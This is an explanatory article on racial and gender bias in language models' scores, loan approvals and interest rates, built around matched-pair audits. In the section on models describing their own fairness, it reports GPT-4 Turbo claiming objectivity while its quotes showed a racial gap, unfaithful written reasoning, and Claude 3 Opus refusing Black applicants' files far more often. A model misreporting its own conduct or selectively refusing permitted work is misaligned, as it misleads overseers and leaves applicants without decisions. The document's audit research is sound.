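# Language model bias in numerical and tabular judgments

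## How a model's number can be biased, and how this is tested

Language model bias in numerical and tabular judgments is a systematic tilt in a model's answers that comes from something other than the evidence in the case. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text by predicting what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A *numerical judgment* is any number or fixed choice the model returns, such as a score, a price, a rate, a rank, or "approve" or "deny". For example, a lender can paste a loan file into a model and ask for an interest rate, and a recruiter can ask for a résumé score from 1 to 10. The model may return only a figure.

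The causes of bias in a language model's prose may also affect its numbers. Public concern about biased models has mostly focused on prose, such as insults, stereotypes and lukewarm letters of recommendation, and has assumed that asking for only a number or a table entry avoids the problem. Structured formats do leave less room for biased wording than a blank page. Anyone can test whether the numbers are biased too, first by looking at how a model produces digits and then by changing a name in a file to see whether the digits change.

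### Where the digits come from

A language model writes a number the way it writes a word, one token at a time, unless someone has connected it to a calculator or a separate scoring program. Tokens are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. The model uses the whole prompt to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The number of tokens in a given number depends on the model. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Llama 2 7B among the models that process one digit at a time and Llama 3.1 8B among those that process several, so Llama 2 7B needs four tokens to write "6.85", including one for the decimal point.

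Each of those steps takes the entire prompt as input, so the applicant's name at the top of the file can affect every digit of the rate at the bottom, though this doesn't establish that it does.

A language model's internal activity seems to contain much of the information about a number before the model writes the first digit. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama 2 7B series of numbers to continue and trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict the next number from the model's internal activity at the end of the input. The probes predicted the right order of magnitude more than 90 percent of the time, although the model often writes the decimal point or final zero that sets the magnitude only late in its answer. They also predicted how much the model's answers would vary if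 it were sampled repeatedly. The printed number is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible numbers, and a cue in the prompt can shift that distribution without changing the number drawn.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, for a number between 1 and 30. Just before the model answered, raising a single internal value changed the number from 17 to 15, even though both runs began by writing the same digit, 1. On another prompt, the same intervention changed the probabilities but the answer stayed at 17, so an auditor who saw only the printed answer would have recorded no effect.

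### Temperature zero and coarse scales

How the software picks a token depends on a setting called temperature. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Auditors like this setting because the same file should then get the same answer. It usually does, but careful auditors still repeat their runs because some variation remains. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes this variation to tiny rounding differences in the hardware, which can change one token and therefore everything after it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) also reports variation at temperature zero.

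The larger problem with temperature zero is that it hides most small differences and exaggerates the few that change which score is most likely. Suppose a model scores an applicant from 1 to 5. Under one name, it gives a 4 a probability of 0.70 and a 3 a probability of 0.30, for an average of 3.70. Under a second name, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, for an average of 3.55. At temperature zero, the model prints the most likely score, which is 4 in both cases. Under a third name, the probability of a 4 falls to 0.48 and that of a 3 rises to 0.52. The average is 3.48, only 0.07 lower than under the second name, but the printed score drops from 4 to 3.

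Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information is lost this way, using chatbot answers instead of applicants. They had models score pairs of answers on a 9-point scale. Using only the most probable score left 17 percent of the pairs tied for GPT-4o and 35 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In about 70 percent of those ties, the average of the score distribution was higher for the answer that human raters preferred.

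A finer scale did not reduce ties for GPT-4o, which tied slightly more often on a 99-point scale, 20 percent of the time. Models also tend to return round numbers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes this of a model that graded text from 0 to 100. The same paper describes a problem with reading the probabilities directly. The model's first token was a single digit, so a program that treated that token as the whole score would read 85 as 8.

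Yes-or-no questions are the coarsest scale, and a test made up mostly of easy cases will make almost any model look fair, because the answer barely depends on who is asking. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), many requests drew a near-certain yes or a near-certain no whoever was asking. The paper therefore also reports demographic effects separately for requests with an average "yes" probability between 5 and 95 percent.

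### Demographic effects, framing effects and plain error

An invented loan file lists an income of $82,000, a request for $310,000 and a credit score of 701. The lender's pricing sheet sets the rate at 6.50 percent. A model quotes 6.75 percent when the applicant is named Emily Walsh and 6.85 percent when she is named Lakisha Washington, with the rest of the file unchanged.

Such a quote can go wrong in three ways. Both applicants would pay at least a quarter of a point too much, which is plain inaccuracy. It harms customers regardless of who they are. The extra tenth of a point for Washington is a *demographic effect*, which is a change in the output caused by a cue to race, gender, age, caste or class when all else stays fixed. Now suppose the loan officer first asks whether the rate should be above or below 9 percent, and both quotes rise to 7.10. This is a *framing effect*, because only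 the presentation has changed. When a number in the prompt shifts the quotes toward it, as the 9 does here, psychologists call the effect anchoring.

Plain inaccuracy deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of bias, because models tend to produce certain numbers regardless of who is being judged. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that on a scale from 2 to 6, two Llama models leaned heavily toward 4, while Qwen 2.5 models leaned toward 2. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models that have gone through instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) avoid endpoints and round values when asked for an arbitrary number. Such a tendency affects every applicant alike, so it doesn't create a gap between groups, but it can hide one, because a model that gives nearly everyone a 4 has little room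 to score one group higher than another.

The way an auditor poses the question is a frame, and its effect can also be confused with the effect of demographics. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, report that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic cue they tried.

### One file, two names

The Walsh and Washington comparison is a *matched-pair audit*, also called a correspondence audit. A single pair is weak evidence of bias because the two names differ in length and rarity as well as in the race they suggest, and the model might give different numbers if run again. A real audit therefore uses hundreds or thousands of files and many names per group.

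Economists developed the method to study employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They picked distinctively white and distinctively Black first names from Massachusetts birth records, checked in a street survey that people associated the names with the intended race, and assigned them to the résumés at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names. Random assignment means only the names can explain the gap, which was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black-sounding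 ones.

In that experiment, employers treated the two groups equally for about 88 percent of the ads, mostly because 83 percent of the ads led to no callback for anyone. The whole gap came from the remaining 12 percent, where employers favored white names more than twice as often as Black names. In audits of models, too, the gap comes from a small share of cases, so spot checks on a handful of files will usually miss it.

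Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero because some companies clearly favored men, others clearly favored women, and the differences canceled out. An average of zero across many employers, or across many prompts and occupations, can therefore occur despite considerable discrimination in both directions.

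Both experiments measured only the first contact, not job offers or wages, and both varied names rather than race itself. A name may also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this using data on mothers' education and found little relation to callback rates. Kline and colleagues could not detect differences in contact rates among first names within the same race and gender group. These checks make social class a smaller concern for American employers, but they don't automatically apply to a language model.

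An auditor can give a model the same résumé twice, changing only the name, because the model carries nothing from one fresh session to the next. A hiring manager would notice the duplicate, so field experiments on employers had to vary other details at random and average out their effects. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses the same-résumé method and asks the model for a one-word yes or no at temperature zero. Only pairs with split answers affect the measured gap. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, there are 40 in which only the white-named résumé gets a yes and 25 in which only the Black-named one does. The gap is then 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 times in 100.

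An auditor also has to confirm that the model picked up the cue. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time.

### Gaps between groups

A matched pair compares two versions of the same file. Regulators often want to compare the real people in one group with the real people in another, which requires different measures. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) sets out the common measures for this.

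The *score gap* is the average score of one group minus the average score of the other. If three applicants from group A score 70, 80 and 90, and three from group B score 60, 75 and 90, the averages are 80 and 75 and the gap is 5 points. For decisions, suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each group and later learns who would have repaid:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
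| Approved | 60 | 45 |
| Would repay | 50 | 40 |
| Would repay and approved | 45 | 32 |

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference in approval rates among all applicants, here 60 percent minus 45 percent, or 15 percentage points. The *equal opportunity gap* is the same difference among qualified applicants only. The lender approved 45 of 50 in one group and 32 of 40 in the other, or 90 percent and 80 percent, so the gap is 10 points. American employment law often uses the *adverse impact ratio* instead, which divides one group's selection rate by the other's. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths" rule flags a ratio below 80 percent. This lender's ratio is 45 to 60, or 75 percent.

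Equal average scores can still lead to unequal decisions. Cyberey and colleagues stress that a score causes harm only when someone acts on it, often to fill a limited number of places. If two applicants from group A score 50 and 90, and two from group B both score 70, the gap between the groups' average scores is zero. But if there is only one place, it goes to the group A applicant who scored 90.

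A model can also pass a matched-pair audit and still produce the table above. Suppose it approves everyone with a credit score of at least 680 and gives the name no weight. Swapping names changes nothing, but if 60 applicants in group A meet that cutoff and only 45 in group B do, the 15-point gap remains. Whether that is unfair depends on how well the credit score tracks repayment in each group, and in this example the model rejects a larger share of group B's good borrowers. Other details, such as a postcode or a college, can stand in for group membership in the same way. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from real teaching applications, the adverse impact ratios barely changed, and models could still infer much of what had been removed. Conversely, a model that marks down every file with a group B name will show equal approval rates if group B's applicants are enough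 better qualified to offset the penalty.

### Units, and evidence of no effect

The reported size of an effect depends on the unit. The callback rates of 9.65 and 6.45 percent differ by 3.20 *percentage points*, but the higher rate is 50 percent above the lower one, and headlines tend to use the second figure. Interest rates need a smaller unit, the *basis point*, which is a hundredth of a percentage point. Lakisha Washington's quote was 10 basis points above Emily Walsh's, or about $310 more in interest over the first year of a $310,000 loan.

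To compare score gaps on different scales, researchers divide each gap by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If résumé scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, a gap of 3 points is 0.25 standard deviations. When a model gives nearly all résumés similar scores, the standard deviation is small, so a trivial gap in raw points can look substantial.

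When an audit finds no statistically significant bias, the effect may be tiny, or the audit may have been too small to detect it. An *equivalence test* distinguishes these cases. The auditor sets a margin beforehand, below which an effect would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out a larger effect in either direction. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used a margin of 0.10 standard deviations and two one-sided tests, one against an effect above +0.10 and one against an effect below −0.10.

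At the usual 5 percent level, a model passes this test if the 90 percent confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, lies wholly inside the margin. With a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, an estimate of 0.02 passes if its interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08 but fails if it runs from −0.15 to 0.19. A conventional test would find no significant difference in either case. The choice of margin is a judgment call, because a
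difference of a tenth of a standard deviation is negligible for one applicant but will cause a lender that processes a million files to turn some people down.

### Tests of what a model writes

Most bias testing has used *text audits*, which examine what a model writes or associates rather than the decisions it makes. Several kinds are widely used.

- **Association tests** measure how strongly a model links a group with an attribute. Early versions compared the internal representations of words and sentences. Abdullah X instead had models spread 100 probability points over possible social ranks for a given surname.
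- **StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs** measure whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more probable than a counterpart that avoids or reverses the stereotype.
- **BBQ** asks questions about short scenes involving people from different groups. In some scenes the text gives too little information to answer, so a stereotype may fill the gap, and in others the text settles the matter.
- **Attitude questions** ask the model directly whether it agrees with a statement about a group, or whether it would treat two people differently.

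These tests mainly measure *representational harms*, such as stereotyping and demeaning language. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) treats *allocation harms*, the unequal distribution of loans, jobs and money, as a separate category. It also cites earlier work finding that measures of internal association correlated poorly with bias in practical tasks. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) argues that a gap in the salaries a model recommends is a more telling measure of bias than a knowledge benchmark. If that is right, an audit that finds no bias in a model's text gives a lender or recruiter little assurance that its numbers are unbiased.

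## Mortgage approvals and interest rates when only race changes

Mortgages suit a matched-pair audit because a loan file is mostly numbers and US law forbids lenders from considering an applicant's race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave language models real applications, changed the stated race, and asked for an approval decision and an interest rate. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical files, and gave Black applicants interest rates that were 35 basis points higher on average.

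### How the experiment worked

The researchers drew 1,000 applications from the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). All were 2022 applications for a conventional 30-year loan on the applicant's main home. Each prompt listed the loan amount, property value, income, state, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) and debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income). The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers made three versions of each application, with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They submitted each version twice, once with the applicant's race given as Black and once as white, for a total of 6,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo answered them at temperature zero in April 2024.

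The model had to reply with only a 1 or 0 for approval and an interest rate from 3 to 10 percent in half-point steps. Any two quotes could therefore differ only by a multiple of 50 basis points, so the 35-basis-point gap is an average. A gap of that size would arise if, for example, the model quoted the Black applicant a rate one step higher in 70 percent of pairs and the same rate in the rest.

A regression then separated the effect of race from that of the credit score:

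outcome = a × credit score + b × Black + loan effect + error

The loan effect is a separate constant for each of the 1,000 applications. It absorbs everything that stays the same across an application's six versions, so *b* measures the Black-white difference within the same application. Since every application appears equally often under both labels, *b* also equals the difference between the Black and white averages. GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96 percent of the white versions and 87 percent of the Black ones, and its average interest rates were 4.38 percent for the white versions and 4.73 percent for the Black ones.

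The researchers chose mortgages partly because strict rules govern them and the models' training data includes the text of those rules, which might have been enough to keep race from affecting the answers. They don't expect banks to let an off-the-shelf chatbot do their underwriting.

### What the gap costs, and who pays most

On a $300,000, 30-year loan at 6.5 percent, the monthly payment is about $1,896. Adding 35 basis points raises it to about $1,966, which is $70 more a month and roughly $25,000 more over the full term.

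Racial gaps were larger for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below the average, Black applicants were 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved, and their interest rates were 47 basis points higher. Bowen and colleagues estimate that the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years on a $334,000 loan, the average amount in the HMDA data. The gaps were also larger for applicants with high debt. The approval gap was probably smaller for strong applicants partly because the model approved nearly all of them. That can't explain the pattern in interest rates, which had room to differ at every credit score.

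The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their exact size. When the researchers repeated the main experiment in July 2024, three months after the first run, the approval gap was 13.5 points and the rate gap was 44 basis points. The standard errors on the approval gaps were about half a point, so sampling error can't account for the five-point increase. Either something in the service or the model's own variability must have changed the answers. A lender that audited the model in April would have underestimated the gap its customers faced in July.

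### Why the credit-score equivalents differ

The research team also converts the gaps into credit-score points. Some versions give 120 points for approvals and 30 for rates, and another, which applies the same formula to different models, gives 52 and 22.

The calculation divides the effect of the Black label by the effect of one standard deviation of credit score, then multiplies the result by that standard deviation, 61 points. For GPT-4 Turbo's approvals, this is 8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61, or about 120 points. Listing an applicant as Black lowered the chance of approval about as much as taking 120 points off a white applicant's score. For interest rates, the calculation is 35.2 ÷ 68.9 × 61, or about 31 points, which the researchers round to 30. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) explicitly attributed both the 120 and the 30 to GPT-4 Turbo in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language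 Model Mortgage Underwriting*, an earlier version of the study. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) did the same in their January conference slides, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*.

The 52 and 22 come from the introduction to the August 2025 version, and they are averages across models from three developers. (The body of that version prints 24 for rates, but its coefficients average about 22.)

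| Model | Approved, white | Approved, Black | Rate gap (basis points) | Rate gap in credit-score points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 | 26 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 | 7 |
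| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 35 | 31 |

All eight models quoted Black applicants higher interest rates, including the three that approved both groups almost equally. Checking approvals alone would have missed the bias in those three. Newer and larger models were not reliably fairer. Claude 3 Opus had a much wider approval gap than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the older GPT-4.

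Converting approval gaps into credit-score points is a poor way to compare models, because the formula divides by the weight a model gives to credit scores. Sonnet's approval gap was only 1.1 percentage points, but it converts to roughly 75 credit-score points because credit scores barely affected Sonnet's approvals. Opus's gap of 9.8 percentage points converts to only about 47. It is safer to compare models using percentage points for approvals and basis points for interest rates.

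### Other groups, and weaker signals of race

In a further experiment, GPT-4 Turbo judged the same applications with a Hispanic label, an Asian label or no mention of race. Compared with no mention of race, a white label lowered the quoted interest rate by 5 basis points and a Black label raised it by 30, so most of the Black-white gap came from higher rates for Black applicants. Hispanic applicants were quoted rates about 17 basis points higher than white applicants, nearly half the Black-white gap, but their approval rate was only 2 percentage points lower. The model treated Asian and white applicants nearly the same.

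When the prompt gave an age instead of a race, the model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and quoted them interest rates 17 basis points higher. There was no significant difference between men and women. The 90 percent confidence interval for the gap in their rates runs from about −2 to +1 basis points, which would pass an equivalence test with any sensible margin.

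A real lender's prompt is unlikely to state the applicant's race, but it would commonly include a name and address. The researchers therefore replaced the race label with names that more than 80 percent of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often than those with white names and quoted them rates 10 basis points higher. This rate gap is the same as in the invented example of Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, and it adds about $20 a month on the $300,000 loan.

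Cities had a smaller effect. For each state, the team compared the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents, counting only cities with more than 50,000 people. The rate gap was 6 basis points, and the approval gap was not significant. The test was weak in much of the country because the two cities had similar shares of Black residents. In Georgia it compared Stonecrest, which is 92 percent Black, with Alpharetta, which is 10 percent Black, but in Montana it compared Great Falls, at 1.2 percent, with Bozeman, at 0.6 percent. Names and cities can also suggest income or class, so their gaps measure the effect of race less cleanly than the gap found with labels. For ordinary use, though, the 10 basis points found with names are probably a better guide than the 35 found with labels.

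### What the model wrote about its own fairness

In March 2024, a month before the main experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It replied that it relied on "objective criteria and general principles of finance" and did not consider personal characteristics.

That answer can differ from the model's interest rates because the two respond to different prompts. A question about discrimination in lending resembles statutes, compliance manuals and company policies in the training data, and developers also train their models to give fair-minded replies to such questions. A loan file followed by a request for two figures resembles other material. One exchange with one model can't establish how often such answers and figures disagree, but a compliance officer who relied on that reply would have approved a model with an 8.5-point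 racial gap.

Claude 3 Opus often declined to judge applicants labeled Black, explaining that lending decisions should rest on financial criteria and not on race. Even with up to ten attempts per prompt, it gave usable answers for only 74 percent of Black applicants, compared with nearly 100 percent of white applicants, whose prompts also stated their race. The principle was sound, but the model applied it only to Black applicants, who in a live system would have waited longer or received no decision.

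The explanations models give for individual decisions are no more dependable. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven more recent models reason in writing before approving or rejecting synthetic loan applications. They added or altered details such as the applicant's religion and looked for changed decisions. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the written reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

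### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions, leaving the race label in place. The approval gap disappeared, and the rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. At a credit score of 654, the rate gap fell from 47 basis points to about 17.

The instruction also lowered the quoted rates for both groups, by 11 basis points for white applicants and 32 for Black applicants. A more legalistic instruction, to comply with the "Fair Lending Act and ECOA" (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act), removed about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the rate gap, but partly by treating white applicants worse. Their approvals fell by 4 points and their rates rose by 18 basis points. Black applicants' rates also rose, by about 7 basis points, so they would have paid more under this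 instruction than with none. Tests of such prompts should therefore measure the outcomes for each group as well as the gap between them.

This is good evidence that a few words can change the output of GPT-4 Turbo when the prompt states the applicant's race. It is much weaker evidence for a lender whose files contain only names, because the researchers didn't test that case and similar instructions have failed in hiring. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suspect that such instructions mask the bias without removing it. They instead used pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white" to estimate a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to race, then adjusted the model's activity along it. This reduced the rate gaps by about a third on average and by around 70 percent at best.

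### Real lenders, and who repays

A racial gap could be defensible in a narrow commercial sense if race helped predict repayment beyond what the rest of the file could. To examine this, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 loans from 2022 to records from Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Those records contain real credit scores and show which borrowers later fell at least 30 days behind.

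When the prompt left out the borrower's race, GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates rose and fell with the premiums that actual lenders had charged, and they predicted late payment better than those premiums did. Nearly all of that predictive power came from the credit score in the prompt, and the rates no longer predicted late payment once the researchers controlled for the score. In the 2024 version of the study, the model's approval decisions matched real lenders' decisions in 92.3 percent of applications, about as often as approving every application would have, because the lenders had approved 92 percent.

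The comparison by the borrowers' actual race is more revealing:

| Who set the rate | Black-white gap (basis points) | Gap after accounting for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 15 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not stated | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 68 | 43 |

The adjusted gaps in the first two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Stating the borrower's race raised the adjusted gap from 6 to 43 basis points on the same loans. The researchers found no significant racial difference in late payments and conclude that the extra charge is hard to reconcile with maximizing profit.

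After adjustment, Black borrowers were 2.5 percentage points less likely to fall behind on payments, but a thousand loans are too few to show whether their risk was really lower. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 points less likely to 6 points more likely, and the average rate of late payment is just under 10 percent. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform. The platform's conventional underwriting model, which excluded race and gender, underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Loans to Black borrowers earned the platform less, which suggests that their prices were relatively favorable. Automated lending therefore doesn't always err in the same direction as GPT-4 Turbo, and leaving race out of the inputs doesn't guarantee accurate prices.

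*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) provides the closest benchmark for approvals. In its confidential application data, applicants' risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' denials. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, and at least some of it reflected risks missing from the data. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was several times larger when the application stated the applicant's race, but was 1.3 points, within the lenders' range, when names signaled it.

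### Other models and newer tests

Cook and Kazinnik's own audit, run in July 2024, covered five open models that a bank could run on its own machines. They built 197 realistic mortgage profiles and changed only the stated race. When given full financial details, all five models quoted Black applicants higher rates, by 5 to 32 basis points on average. Most quotes were the same for both versions of a profile, but 17 to 42 percent differed, depending on the model.

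Results were very different with a barer prompt that gave only a credit score and a race. Command R charged Black applicants 97 basis points less under the bare prompt and 23 more under the full one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the extra detail widened the gap from 13 to 32 basis points. An audit that omits details a lender would include can therefore get the direction of the bias wrong. The gap also varied with the role assigned to the model. Under the full prompt, Mistral v0.3 charged Black applicants 14 basis points more when the prompt described it as a white loan officer and 7 more when the prompt described it as a Black one.

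Cook and Kazinnik also replaced the race label with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young. With full details, the gaps ranged from 1 to 16 basis points. These gaps are harder to attribute to race alone, because nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the comparison also varies religion.

Bowen and colleagues and Cook and Kazinnik tested only models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced several times. Newer models may not show the same gaps, especially since Gao and colleagues found that the race gap in hiring reversed between model generations. In lending, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27 percent of applications with white names and 27.13 percent of the same applications with Black names, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear race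 gap in consumer credit.

Other recent results point in the opposite direction from the older ones. Besides favoring minority religions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often in the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues. Their method reports only biases mostly absent from a model's reasoning, so it doesn't fully show who gains and loses. In tests published by the Manhattan Institute (2026), most models chose women slightly more often than men when picking between candidates for promotions, university places and loans.

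Bias can also affect the checks that precede a mortgage approval. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as finding unexplained deposits in a bank statement. The models often made mistakes, and the best scored 80.8 percent. The researchers then inserted deposits that differed only in the sender's name and asked the models which could be of foreign origin. Overall, the models flagged 15.7 percent of deposits from senders with English names and 74.0 percent of those from senders with non-English names. The deposits were ordinary transfers through ACH, the American interbank network, so the name was the only hint of a foreign source. Four of the models flagged every deposit whose sender's name was in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Rewriting those names in the Latin alphabet lowered the average flag rate across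 all seven models from 92.4 to 52.9 percent.

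## Loan and income tables rewritten as text

Mortgage applications start as rows in a database, and someone has to turn a row into text before a language model can read it. Researchers call this step *serialization*. It involves choices unrelated to the applicant, such as whether to write a list or a sentence. These choices affect both a model's accuracy and the size of its gaps between men and women.

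### One row in several formats

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested seven formats on loan applications. An invented row looks like this in three of them:

| Format | The same row |
|---|---|
| JSON | {age: 41, sex: female, loan duration: 24 months, purpose: car repair} |
| GReaT | age is 41, sex is female, loan duration is 24 months, loan purpose is car repair |
| LIFT | A 41-year-old female is applying for a loan for 24 months for car repair. |

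The other four are a bulleted list, a string of short sentences, and the code for a table in HTML and in LaTeX. All seven state the same facts, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, because the researchers also tidied up the column names for some formats, including LIFT. The original names in the Ghanaian data include "xperience" and "educatn".

The applications came from three public datasets, one each from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Each dataset had between 614 and 1,451 applications. The team set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and asked ten open models whether each applicant was likely to repay. Eight were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and the other two were FinMA models, which had extra training on financial tasks.

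The models performed poorly on F1, a measure that penalizes both rejecting good borrowers and approving bad ones. With JSON, no model beat logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier trained on the same tables. On the German data, none beat even a rule that gives every applicant the same answer. Other formats sometimes helped, but the best one depended on the model and the country. GReaT and LIFT gave the best results on the Ghanaian data, while the list and the short sentences did best on the German data. Overall, GReaT and LIFT tended to raise F1 scores and widen the gaps between men and women.

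The next table gives equal opportunity gaps for the JSON format, in percentage points. A positive number means the model approved qualified men more often than qualified women.

| Model | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 38 | −3 | 35 |
| Logistic regression | −8 | 5 | −1 |
| FinMA-7B-full | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | −4 | −11 |
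| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | −2 | 2 | 17 |

A model that gives every applicant the same answer has no gap, and Azime and colleagues report that the models often did this, so the zeros for Llama 3 8B aren't evidence of good judgment. Large gaps can also arise by chance. Random guessing, shown in the first row, can't take gender into account, yet it produced larger gaps on the German and American data than any language model did. The test sets contained only about 120 to 290 applicants, most of them men, so a gap of 13 or 17 points is weak evidence about a particular model. Comparisons between formats are more reliable because the applicants stay the same and only the layout changes.

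### Why a table doesn't keep stereotypes out

A conventional classifier stores "female" as a code such as 0 or 1 and learns what the code predicts only from the rows it trains on. A language model reads the word itself and can draw on whatever its training text has taught it about women, jobs and debt. It can do the same with column names and with values such as "single" or "foreign worker". This is also why people want to use language models on tables. A model that already associates savings with repayment needs few past loans to learn from, but it also brings its associations with words like "female" to the task.

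*FinTrust* (2025) gives an example from a German credit dataset. The researchers asked the model Qwen3 to predict whether a customer would default, and altered sensitive details in the customer's record. Qwen3 predicted default for the original record and for every altered version except one, which described the customer as a single man. For that version it predicted that he would repay, even though its written reasoning included the statement that being single might be "a slight negative".

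Azime and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer. In their estimates, the arbitrary loan ID strongly influenced most decisions on the American loans. They consider this analysis inconclusive overall, but a lender can delete the ID column without losing useful information.

*Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) collects nine financial datasets, some of which replace the column names with meaningless symbols to protect customers' privacy. A language model has little to associate with these symbols, but it also loses most of its advantage over a conventional classifier.

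### Changes that should make no difference

Meaningless names don't make a language model's predictions stable, however. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Just Because You Can, Doesn't Mean You Should*, tested this with artificial numbers, so that no model could have seen the data before. Each outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise:

outcome = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₀X₁₀ + noise

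Researchers put solved examples in the prompt and asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the outcome for 1,000 new rows. Then they changed an irrelevant detail, such as the variables' names or the order of the examples, and measured how much the average error changed.

Renaming variables like "X0" to names like "First_Variable" changed the average error by 82 percent in the worst case, which used ten examples. In the same setting, reversing the order of the examples raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48. Predicting the average outcome for every row would have given an error of 1.59, so the reversal removed most of the model's gain from the examples. Ordinary linear regression, trained on 4,000 rows, had an error of 0.08, and neither change would have affected it.

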